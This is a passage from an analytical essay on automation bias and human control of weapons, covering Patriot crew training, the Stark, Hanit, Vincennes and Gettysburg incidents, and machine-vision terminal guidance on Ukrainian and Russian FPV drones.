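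Hawley claims that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because a human check adds something only if the person sometimes disagrees with the computer for good reasons. This is a little too strong. Alpha Battery's officers belonged to the same battalion as the crew that shot down the F/A-18, and they still refused to fire on a false missile track.

By 2017, Hawley was also no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. People are very poor at watching a machine for hours and stepping in at the right moment, and he thought it might be unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably.

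### Weapon Safe

The laboratory also recommended giving operators back effective control, which led to a new setting called Weapon Safe. Under this setting, an operator must explicitly consent to engaging a track. The previous safeguard, keeping launchers in standby, had failed to prevent the loss of the F/A-18. Hawley said in Armed Forces Journal that Weapon Safe does the same thing as standby "but without the downside".

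Weapon Safe might have prevented the F/A-18 shoot-down, since the tactical director never meant to order a shot. But a crew that believed a missile was incoming could still have consented to fire. It probably would not have saved the Tornado, because that crew chose to fire.

Asking for consent also takes time. A crew has enough time when one or two missiles arrive, but Hawley warned in 2017 that operators who control the system too tightly could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. Somebody still has to judge when the extra check is worth the delay. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each change to the equipment created a need for more training.

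### Rehearsing the errors of 2003

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching soldiers how to query the computer's classification of a track. These improvements addressed the error that had killed three airmen, but the courses were not much longer, and most of the changes were additions to an old curriculum.

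Hawley and colleagues warned in 2006 that once instructors put an unusual event into the programme, repetition turns it into another routine. Crews may then learn to recognise the false missile of 2003 without learning that the computer can fail in other ways. Hawley and Mares add that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because the trainees recognise it and start to exploit what they know about it. These concerns fit Hawley's report that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when operators met unexpected events they had not trained for.

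Crews who study two famous mistakes may also become suspicious of every alarm, which would reduce fratricide without improving their judgement. Suppose a crew sees 500 missile alarms, of which 100 are real, the same proportion as in the earlier illustration for Iraq. The approval rates in this table are invented.

| Crew | Real missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft fired on | Share of shots aimed at real missiles |
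|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every alarm | 100 of 100 | 400 of 400 | 20% |
| Doubts every alarm equally and approves half | 50 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 20% |
| Approves 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones | 95 of 100 | 40 of 400 | 70% |

The suspicious crew fires on half as many friendly aircraft as the trusting crew, but it lets 50 missiles through, and its shots are no more likely to be aimed at a real missile. Only the third crew can tell real alarms from false ones. An inspector who counted only fratricides would conclude that the suspicious crew's training had worked, so a fair test has to include real attacks as well as false alarms.

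Hawley and his co-authors described the third crew's skill as "situation-specific trust", which is close to calibrated trust. Soldiers would learn where Patriot is and isn't reliable, and why. To teach this, the Army would first have to test Patriot until it failed and then be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. Even then, the laboratory's researchers were not sure that well-prepared operators could do it.

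### The preparation for PDB-6

The Army soon had a chance to see how its crews were doing, because it planned to test Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a new version of Patriot's software meant to fix many of the faults of 2003. It would test the software together with a Fire Coordination Center, a battalion command post similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. If the new post worked, it would take over firing decisions from the two soldiers in each battery's cabin. Hawley's team watched a test unit train from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006.

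The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews missed their performance goals. Hawley blamed familiar faults: trainers focused on getting through the events, paid too little attention to the air battle, set inadequate standards and gave poor feedback. In the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections.

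Testers also rewrote many events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the results hard to interpret. A poorly prepared crew's failure with new software could be the fault of either the crew or the software, and success at an easier version of the test shows little. The Army Evaluation Center still concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Officials seeking permission to field the software mostly ignored the training problems.

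This suggests that the Army was measuring the wrong thing. It does not show that good training fails, since the test crews had not had any. Hawley and Mares similarly warn commanders not to confuse a certified crew with a qualified one. They describe, and largely admire, one battalion's programme, which expected soldiers to pass the entry-level crew standard within 180 days of arriving and the advanced standard within 270. People in the Patriot community told the researchers that the entry-level certificate was a "learners permit". Eight hours of practice on every one of those 270 days would total only 2,160 hours, less than half of Norman's 5,000, although his total also includes time at an Army school.

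### The deliberate-practice demonstration

Hawley's team then tried to show the Army what better training would look like. They used deliberate practice, in which a trainee works on a skill over a long period while an expert watches, corrects mistakes at once and has the trainee try again. Much of the training the team had seen in Patriot units was closer to free play. Crews ran scenarios without close supervision, and often nobody explained why a decision had been good or bad.

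The team worked with the Army's Air Defense School to assemble stand-alone simulators, prototype lessons and a group of experienced soldiers as instructors. The simulators mattered because Patriot's built-in trainer did not suit the middle stages of learning. Crews often arrived at the Army's advanced training facility needing extensive remedial work before they could use it. The participants came from an operational unit, the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery.

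The demonstration was meant to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how people would receive it. Hawley reports positive results on all three but gives no scores and describes no comparison group. The people who ran the demonstration also advocated the method. The results are encouraging, but they give little indication of how much the crews' judgement improved.

The air-defence community liked the simulators, and units became able to acquire them, but the Army did little to adopt deliberate practice, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Hawley persuasively attributes this to how the Army handles test findings. When testers find a fault in equipment, the programme's manager must produce a plan to fix it before the Army will release the equipment, but when they find a fault in training, they can only tell the commands that run the schools and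 units, which need not reply. Deliberate practice also depends on expert instructors and on soldiers who stay in the job for years, and the personnel system did not make either easy to provide.

Training still fell short in 2011. Hawley quoted J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, on the latest Patriot test at the time. Gilmore found that the increasingly complex system needed more expertise than the Army's training standard required. The Army's own evaluators had concluded almost exactly the same thing about PDB-6.

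### Training a decade after the war

Between 2014 and 2016, researchers working for the Army Research Institute also studied Patriot training. For *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) drew on interviews with 55 trainers and leaders and watched two battalions go through certification before deploying overseas.

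Those exercises were in some respects much better than the drills of 2003. A specialist team from outside the battalion ran three or four simulated air battles a day, based them on the enemy the unit might face, added surprises, and reviewed each battle with the crews afterwards. Even so, most of the work was procedural, and a situation that called for a real decision came up in only about every other battle. When a crew did badly, trainers ran the same scenario or a close variation again, so the crew could improve by repeating the steps without understanding them.

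Restrictive rules of engagement reduced crews' practice further. If headquarters has to approve a shot, the crew's job is mostly to ask for permission correctly. By restricting crews they do not trust, commanders may therefore deprive those crews of the practice that would make them more trustworthy.

Staffing had not improved much either. A sergeant normally sits in the assistant's seat in the cabin, but the researchers saw lower-ranking soldiers in it, including one private who sat there routinely. Many of the people responsible for training a battery had received little preparation for that role.

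Graves and colleagues built a desktop trainer to give soldiers more practice at making decisions. It was set in a fictional war over the south-eastern United States and based on situations that experienced Patriot soldiers had described, including misclassified tracks and attacks by anti-radiation missiles. Soldiers at Fort Bragg in North Carolina rated their own skills before and after using it. Their ratings rose in all eleven areas, six of them by a statistically significant amount. However, soldiers who feel more skilled do not necessarily make better decisions, and unwarranted confidence was part of the problem in 2003.

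The same researchers also considered the opposite error, in which a crew lets through a missile or aircraft carrying a weapon of mass destruction. They thought this could do far more harm than a fratricide, but they found no recent American case of it. Trainers therefore had two well-known examples of too much trust and none of too much doubt, which made it easier to produce the suspicious crew described in the table.

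The institute's research ended in May 2016 and Hawley's assessment dates from January 2017, so neither is enough to judge how well Patriot crews train in 2026.

### The comparison with Aegis

Another way to look for the effect of training is to compare Patriot with Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles that defends US Navy cruisers and destroyers. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the two systems had very similar automatic functions, but that the Army had organised itself to favour the machine's decisions and the Navy to favour people's.

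| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Can fire unless a person stops it | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic identification of tracks | One automatic mode | Separate sets of rules that a crew can activate one by one or together |
| Official approach | Automatic mode as the default (2002 guidance) | Preference for human decisions |
| People involved | Two deciding in the cabin, with a battalion post above | Several qualified officers and sailors |
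| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may fail |

If the Navy does suffer less from automation bias, the table offers at least four possible reasons, and training is only one of them. A larger team may catch more errors even if its members are no better trained. Automation that a crew can switch on piece by piece also gives them more chances to intervene than Patriot's nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode. The two services also faced different threats in different surroundings. CSET's researchers give no count of engagements, so readers cannot calculate error rates. Kahn and colleagues argue that an organisation's policies as a whole shape automation bias, and they do not single out training.

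The Navy's record also makes the contrast less clear. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET study, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. The study concludes that people who have learned to be sceptical of a machine can still misread it under extreme stress.

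That is plausible, but the training manual that Hawley and Mares quote to show the Navy's scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shoot-down. They report that the Navy reconsidered its training because of the shoot-down and spent more than ten years on research. The Navy reached much the same advice that they were giving the Army, which was to build expertise, practise adapting to unfamiliar situations and train whole teams. The *Vincennes* crew was trained before the Navy did this research, so its performance is not evidence of how well the approach works.

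Teaching crews to doubt their equipment does not by itself make them less likely to fire. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but it also tells crews to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado reasoned in much the same way.

Israeli Patriot crews would be a better comparison because they train much longer on the same weapon, but they also have an extra officer in the cabin. To isolate the effect of training, the Army would need to give two groups of crews the same software, staffing and rules, train only one group by deliberate practice, and then test both on a mix of real attacks and false alarms that neither had seen before.

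## Warships hit with their automatic defences switched off

The crews of two warships made the opposite mistake to the Patriot crews of 2003, who let an automatic defence fire when it should have waited. Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in 1987, killing 37 sailors, and a Hezbollah missile hit the Israeli corvette *Hanit* off Beirut in 2006, killing four. Both ships carried weapons that could shoot down a missile without waiting for an order, and neither crew fired them. It was reasonable for the officers not to let the weapons fire by themselves, since they might hit a friendly aircraft, but that risk is a much weaker explanation for why nobody was ready to fire them by hand.

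### What Phalanx and Barak do by themselves

Phalanx is a radar-controlled Gatling gun that fires about 3,000 20-millimetre rounds a minute at missiles within roughly a mile of the ship. One radar searches for targets, and a computer calculates from an object's speed and course whether it threatens the ship. A second radar tracks both the target and the gun's own bullets, so the computer can correct its aim while firing. The Exocet, the French missile that hit the *Stark*, flies at about 600 miles an hour and would cross that last mile in six seconds. The argument for automatic mode is that this leaves a person almost no time to decide anything.

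The gun's automatic mode is called "AAW Auto" (AAW stands for anti-air warfare), and a separate "hold fire" control can keep it from shooting. In "AAW Manual" it searches for and tracks targets, but an operator does the firing. In standby it has power but cannot fire, as the Patriot launchers in Iraq were after the loss of the Tornado.

Barak is an Israeli system that does the same job as the Phalanx gun, but with small guided missiles that reach several miles further. Once the crew sets it to automatic, it can pick out an incoming missile, launch an interceptor and steer it to the target. The interceptors launch vertically, so the ship does not have to turn to use them. The *Stark* had only one Phalanx, and the ship's own structure blocked its fire in some directions.

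Three days after the attack, Captain Glenn Brindel, who commanded the *Stark*, said he normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. An industry source disputed this in the Associated Press' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, saying that a crew could program the gun to look only for things moving as fast as a rocket. Such a filter would protect helicopters and slow patrol aircraft, but it would give less protection to a fast jet flying low toward the ship, because a jet can match an Exocet's speed. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended the manual setting as correct under rules of engagement meant to avoid a diplomatic incident. Brindel's preference for manual was probably reasonable on an ordinary day in the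 Gulf.

### The attack on the *Stark*

During their war, Iran and Iraq also attacked merchant ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *No Higher Honor* counts 283 Iraqi attacks on shipping by the end of 1987. The United States was on fairly good terms with Iraq, and Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day, according to an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Crews of American radar planes labelled these flights "strike support general" rather than hostile.

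Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's investigation. The copy released under the Freedom of Information Act (Department of the Navy, 2018) blanks out Sharp's opinions but includes his findings, which are almost minute by minute. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer in the timeline, was in charge of the combat information centre, the room from which the crew would fight the ship.

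| Local time, 17 May 1987 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | Brindel visits the combat information centre, hears that an Iraqi jet is flying south and tells Moncrief to watch it closely |
| 20:50 | The sailor who operates Phalanx leaves for the toilet without telling Moncrief |
| 20:58 | The *Stark*'s radar picks up the jet. Brindel has just left the bridge for his cabin, and nobody tells him |
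| 21:03 | With the jet 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asks to send it a standard warning. Moncrief answers, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The jet turns toward the *Stark* at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody in the room notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first Exocet. Moncrief sees that it has turned and sends for Brindel, but the crew cannot find him |
| 21:08 | The jet fires again. The *Stark* sends two radio warnings, and a sailor arms the launchers for chaff, metal strips that confuse a missile's radar |
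| 21:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

Accounts of the gun's setting conflict. Brindel told reporters that his crew was switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. Sharp found that it was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had even switched it to manual. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, it was off until 21:08 and in standby after that. Sharp's version deserves the most weight because his team questioned the participants in formal hearings. Brindel also said at first that he was in the command centre during the attack, but Sharp found that he was in his cabin until the first missile hit.

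Brindel may still have believed what he said about the gun. Sharp found that Brindel thought the ship was in a state of readiness called Condition III Yellow, while Moncrief and the weapons control officer thought it was in Condition III White, which demanded less. The released findings do not include what each condition required of Phalanx, so linking this misunderstanding to the gun is an inference.

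Standby would also explain why Brindel reported no alarm from Phalanx, which puzzled officials in the first week. They told the Associated Press that the system should have sounded one even in manual, but in standby it may not have been searching. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, however, Phalanx does begin to search in standby, and if that is right, the lack of an alarm is still unexplained.

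Manual mode might not have helped much, because it needs an operator. At 21:04 the senior technician sent a sailor to find the missing operator, whose seat was still empty when the missiles arrived. Under the decision rule in the first section, an absent operator strengthens the case for automatic mode, because manual mode then provides hardly any defence.

### Whether the *Stark* could have defended itself

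Sharp concluded that the *Stark*'s combat system, if the crew had used it properly, could have defended the ship "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit". The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quoted this from the version released in October 1987. Besides Phalanx, the combat system included anti-aircraft missiles, a 76-millimetre gun, chaff, and fire-control radars whose beam a pilot would notice. Sharp's conclusion therefore depends largely on what the crew could have done about the aircraft before it fired, and it would still have some force if Phalanx had been useless.

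Three days before the attack on the *Stark*, the crew of the destroyer *Coontz* prepared for a possible attack when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles. They asked the pilot to identify himself and, while waiting for an answer, turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher rail and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward the ship, but he may never have meant to, so the encounter is weak evidence that these measures would have stopped an attack. The same measures were available to the *Stark*, and none of them required a gun in automatic mode.

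Phalanx itself had intermittently failed one of its routine tests because of a badly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. Brindel knew of the fault but did not report it formally. He believed the defective part was on order, and his combat systems officer had told him that the gun worked in "Battle Short", a setting that overrides protective cut-outs. The ship's readiness report on the day of the attack did not mention the fault either, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The crew had last fired the gun on 22 March and had let a required calibration lapse, partly because they wrongly thought they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas. Officials who spoke to the Associated Press still insisted that the gun would have worked if someone had switched it to automatic. They may be right, but the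 crew had little basis for knowing this because they had not fired it for eight weeks.

The ship's sensors may never have detected the missiles. No operator reported seeing either one on a screen. The SLQ-32, which detects the radar in a missile's nose, should have recognised an Exocet. Its operator had switched off the audible alarm because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. This is the kind of disuse that Parasuraman and Riley traced to false alarms. The device's library of missile signals may also have been out of date. In a trial off Puerto Rico on 14 May, a cruiser and a frigate of the *Stark*'s class defended themselves against simulated Exocets but sometimes lost track of the incoming missile. Brindel later wrote in a published letter, reported in the Associated Press' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised".

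His argument has some merit for the missiles but very little for the aircraft, which the crew tracked continuously from 21:01. A lookout also saw the first launch but took the light for something on the surface. Two minutes later he reported an inbound missile, and the message reached the bridge and a sailor in the combat information centre but not Moncrief.

The ship's heading made this worse. The *Stark* held a course of 300 degrees, and the missiles came from about 270, 30 degrees off the port bow. That was near the limit of the arc that Phalanx, mounted toward the stern, could cover, and the missiles may have flown along the edge of its blind zone. Switching Phalanx to automatic might therefore have achieved nothing by itself. A turn of about 60 degrees to starboard would have put the missiles directly abeam, and a frigate could probably have completed it in the four minutes after the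 jet turned.

The House Armed Services Committee reached the most defensible conclusion. According to Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), its report said that nothing the *Stark* could have done would have ruled out a hit, but that measures the crew did not take could have made one less likely. This is compatible with Sharp's finding, which was about what the ship was capable of rather than what anyone could have guaranteed.

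### What the *Stark*'s officers knew

The threat had changed over several days and then again within minutes, but Brindel and Moncrief had warnings. Iraqi jets had begun flying their attack runs further south, into the waters where the *Stark* was to patrol. The regional command sent the ship a message about this on 14 May and another on 16 May that stressed the danger of an indiscriminate attack. Brindel attended a briefing on the same flights the day before he sailed. On the night of the attack, the *Coontz* repeatedly reported by radio that the jet was flying a ship-attack profile.

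The crew had a long run of harmless encounters behind them. The Iraqi air force had flown about 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them American warships. But that record is statistically compatible with a chance of nearly one in 100 that any given mission would end in an attack on an American warship. It also gave the crew little information about a jet that had just turned straight toward them. By 21:05 the friendly aircraft that Brindel worried about were no longer much of a reason to keep the gun from firing. Moncrief was best placed to see this, but he did not notice the turn for about two minutes.

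Brindel later gave another reason for restraint. He said an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian airliner full of pilgrims, in 1985 as he remembered it, and that senior officials had drilled the episode into every commander in the Gulf. The Navy could not immediately confirm the story, and Brindel told it after losing his command, when he had an obvious interest in defending his conduct. The initial briefing to the *Stark* rated a deliberate attack on an American warship as unlikely, but it also called indiscriminate attack a significant danger, and the rules of engagement stated plainly that the force did not intend "to absorb a first attack".

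Sharp's board recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. Admiral Frank Kelso reprimanded them instead, and both left the Navy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, one of his reasons was that the attack had come from a source nobody considered likely to be hostile. That fairly describes what people expected of Iraq, but the command's own messages had warned of a mistaken attack, and Iraq said the attack was a mistake.

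### INS *Hanit*, 2006

The *Hanit* was enforcing a blockade about ten nautical miles off Beirut on 14 July 2006, two days after war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah. It carried Barak, a Phalanx gun, decoys and jamming equipment. That evening Hezbollah fired a C-802, a Chinese-designed, radar-guided anti-ship missile supplied by Iran. The missile struck near the stern, killed four sailors and started a fire, but the ship returned to port under its own power. Israeli officials first thought a drone packed with explosives had hit the ship, which suggests they had little expectation of a missile attack.

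The Israeli navy's inquiry found that an officer on board had deactivated the defensive system, reportedly without telling the captain. If that is right, the *Hanit*'s captain, like Brindel, was wrong about the state of his ship. The navy said readiness was low because the air force was flying many missions over the area, and an automatic defence might have fired on one of its aircraft. Its other reason was that it had no intelligence that Hezbollah had such a missile.

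The inquiry weakened the second reason. Israeli intelligence reportedly had information as early as 2003 from which the navy could have concluded that Hezbollah might have the C-802. Analysts ashore could therefore have known about the threat, though the officer at the console probably could not. On the *Stark*, the officers had received the relevant warnings themselves. The *Hanit*'s crew was therefore less to blame than the *Stark*'s officers, and the people who briefed the crew were more to blame.

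The first reason, the risk to friendly aircraft, was valid but incomplete. When the war began, both an attack on the ship and an accident with a friendly aircraft became much more likely, and an officer who thought only about the accident would conclude that automatic mode had become a worse idea. The navy and air force could have eased the conflict between these two risks by keeping aircraft out of a strip between the ship and the coast. The crew could also have left the sensors running and let a person decide whether to launch. Turning the system off protected Israeli pilots no better than holding its fire would have, and it removed the ship's chance of a warning.

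The head of the navy, Major General David Ben Ba'ashat, argued that the hit could not have been prevented. He may have meant that Barak would have missed, which nobody can disprove because the system was off. A C-802 flying low over the sea is a difficult target, and any single engagement can fail. But Israel had fitted Barak to its ships to stop missiles of this kind, so switching it on would presumably have improved the odds. He may instead have meant that a reasonable officer would not have expected the missile, which is a better defence of the ship's crew than of his headquarters.

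### From the *Stark* to Iran Air 655

After the *Stark* was hit, the Navy wanted captains to be quicker to defend their ships. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described its response in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Revised rules of engagement clarified commanders' authority to act when an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent, and superiors emphasised that commanders did "not have to be shot at before responding". In September 1987 the United States also warned all countries in the region that aircraft could be in danger if they failed to answer American ships or flew in a threatening manner.

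The rules in force before the attack already required captains to protect their ships and not to wait for the first blow. Afterwards, the rules changed largely in emphasis, and Brindel's reprimand must have reinforced that change. Some harmful effects soon appeared. On 8 June 1988 the frigate *Halyburton* almost continuously challenged an airliner landing at Dubai. A British Airways crew acknowledged, turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

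Another reaction, according to a sailor's memoir published by the U.S. Naval Institute, was that the Navy decided to send no more frigates to the Gulf, because the *Stark* had failed to protect itself despite having better air defences than the sailor's own ship. If the Navy did decide this, it did not keep to it, since the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* was in action there in July 1988.

On 3 July the *Montgomery* and the cruiser *Vincennes* were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian civil and military aircraft shared. The airliner was 27 minutes late, and its route took it toward the ships. A sailor on the *Vincennes* saw an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment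 pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew on. Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing steadily. Captain Will Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited for more evidence. He decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, listed 16 grounds on which Rogers had primarily based the decision, one of which was "The Stark incident." In another passage he included the thought of the *Stark* among the human factors at work that morning. He therefore supports the claim that the earlier attack influenced Rogers, but does not say how much. Most of the other grounds concerned the aircraft itself, including its course, its failure to answer warnings and its supposed descent. The released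 version of Rogers's own list of what he had considered does not mention the *Stark*, although one entry is blank.

Fogarty also recommended leaving the rules of engagement unchanged, so he evidently did not blame the revision. Crowe believed Rogers had no other prudent course, given what Rogers thought he knew. Brindel, who had no inside knowledge of the decision, told a reporter the day after the shoot-down that the 1987 attack on the *Stark* had probably contributed to it. On this evidence, the attack did influence the decision, but nobody can say whether Rogers would have held fire without it.

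According to the inquiry, Rogers made the decision to fire and turned the key himself, though the *Vincennes* is sometimes cited as a case of a machine killing by mistake. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order. The other was in automatic with "hold fire" on, so the crew had kept it from shooting by itself even during a gunfight. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. In that respect the crew used their automation too little, because they trusted what a colleague was shouting more than what was on their screens.

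The investigators disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought a single piece of information was unlikely to have settled the matter with so little time left. He accepted that the equipment could have helped the captain more, since the large screens in front of him did not display altitude. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to modify the displays and to test operators for their ability to handle combat stress.

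Recent experience may also have misled the crews. In the month before the shoot-down, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. An officer who judged by those numbers would think an unidentified aircraft was almost certainly military. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region every week, and nearly all went unchallenged. The Navy first sent its ships airline schedules on 28 June, five days before the *Vincennes* fired.

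The *Stark* and the *Vincennes* faced an unidentified or ambiguous aircraft for about the same length of time, and each crew acted on the lesson of an earlier incident. Stronger warnings made captains more willing to shoot but did not help them tell an attacker from an airliner. Retraining Patriot crews similarly risked making them more reluctant to fire without making them better at identifying targets.

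### The Red Sea, 2024

The Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, and American warships there had to expect drones and missiles almost daily. They usually shot these down many miles away. On 30 January 2024, however, a cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship destroyed it with its Phalanx gun, according to American officials who spoke to CNN. This was the gun's first reported use in the campaign.

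The Navy has not said publicly whether Phalanx was in automatic or an operator fired it, or why the ship's longer-range defences had not stopped the missile earlier. The distance makes automatic mode plausible, because a missile at an Exocet's speed would have been about six seconds from the ship. An alert operator with the gun in manual might still have fired in time if the radar had been tracking the missile for some time. The *Gravely* incident is good evidence that a close-in gun can save a ship in the circumstances it was designed for, but it does not yet show which mode a captain should choose.

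Captains fear hitting friendly aircraft, and this happened in the same campaign. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 flying from the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which the cruiser was there to protect. Both aviators ejected and survived. The *Gettysburg* also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The strike group had been defending itself against Houthi missiles and drones, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles.

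The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, treated the shots as the captain's decision and found it wrong given everything he could have known. It also criticised the crew for not challenging the mistake forcefully enough and found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the strike group. Problems with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had made the crew's information less reliable. The exact settings of the *Gettysburg*'s Aegis system that night are not public, but as with the *Vincennes*, the findings describe people who misidentified an aircraft and a captain who ordered the launch. Human control of the launch did not protect the pilots, who were returning to their own carrier.

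## Drones with machine-vision guidance in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both attack with small drones that pilots fly by radio, and both jam each other's signals. Developers in both countries have responded with software that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, that tactical lessons about drones and jamming "can become outdated within weeks". An army in Ukraine may therefore have only weeks to learn what its systems can do, whereas Patriot crews and ships' captains had years, even if they often learned the wrong thing. By the time a system has been tested, the enemy may already have changed the conditions it was tested in.

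### What the guidance does

The most common weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small explosive-carrying aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Guidance software on a small onboard computer then follows that object in the camera's picture and steers the drone toward it for the last part of the flight. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) compares this tracking to the autofocus on a consumer camera. The drone keeps steering toward the target even if jamming breaks the radio link.

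Some versions follow a patch of contrast, whatever it belongs to. Others use a model trained on pictures of vehicles and other objects, which helps the drone hold its target against a cluttered background. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder in November 2025 that if he marks a point when he is two or three kilometres from a car, his software will adjust the aim onto the car. This helps when the target is a speck on the screen, but on a road with several vehicles the software could presumably pick the wrong one.

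A person normally still chooses the target. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, and Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that pilots still fly the drones manually until the final approach. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russian developers describe their Tyuvik drone, which entered serial production in May 2025, in similar terms. But one user told Kuzakov and Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda that the software can mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see. A pilot who approves such a mark is trusting a label, much as Patriot crews did in 2003. Unlike those crews, who could abort a missile in flight, the pilot cannot call back a drone that has lost its link.

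### What jamming does to a pilot

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in March 2025, draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around whatever they protect, so they cut the pilot's link to the drone in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot most needs it. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and a delay of two or three seconds makes a fast vehicle very hard to hit. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jammers also frequently disrupted Ukrainian drones.

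Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment, but by late 2024 they were common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor. A pilot who used to hit trucks by hand could therefore start missing them even though neither his drone nor his skill had changed. Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank and said that without machine-vision guidance "we simply could not hit it". Jamming strengthens the case for automation mainly by making manual control less effective, as a mass attack does with a ship's gun.

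### Published success rates

The published figures come from interviews and officials' estimates rather than trials. The highest is a claim by developers, which Euromaidan Press repeats from a Forbes article.

| Control | Attacks that succeed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, new pilots | As low as 10% | A Ukrainian official, July 2024 (The Christian Science Monitor) |
| Manual, most units | 30–50% | The same official |
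| Manual, most missions with cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators (CSIS, 2025) |
| Manual, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators (CSIS, 2025) |
| Guided | 70–80% | Interviewees from several military organisations and companies (CSIS, 2025) |
| Guided | 80% | Developers (Euromaidan Press) |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is true if pilots would otherwise succeed 20 percent of the time. But the gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. It would be seven- or eightfold for a new pilot who succeeds 10 percent of the time without guidance, and less than double for a skilled pilot who succeeds 40 percent of the time.

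The success rate for guided drones may also overstate how well the software works, because it is unclear whether the rate covers every drone that took off or only those that got close enough to lock on. The latter would leave out drones lost on the way. Operators told CSIS that they expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but perhaps not where the armour is thin. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This adds little to the success rates, since a rate of about 12 percent already implies eight or nine drones per hit, and 75 percent implies between one and two.

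The Forbes article is less favorable, reporting that front-line commanders saw mixed results and that human pilots remained superior. This most plausibly means that guidance helps a great deal when jamming is heavy and the pilot is inexperienced, and much less when a good pilot has a clear link. Nobody has measured at what point the advantage disappears.

### Fog, decoys and the wrong sensor

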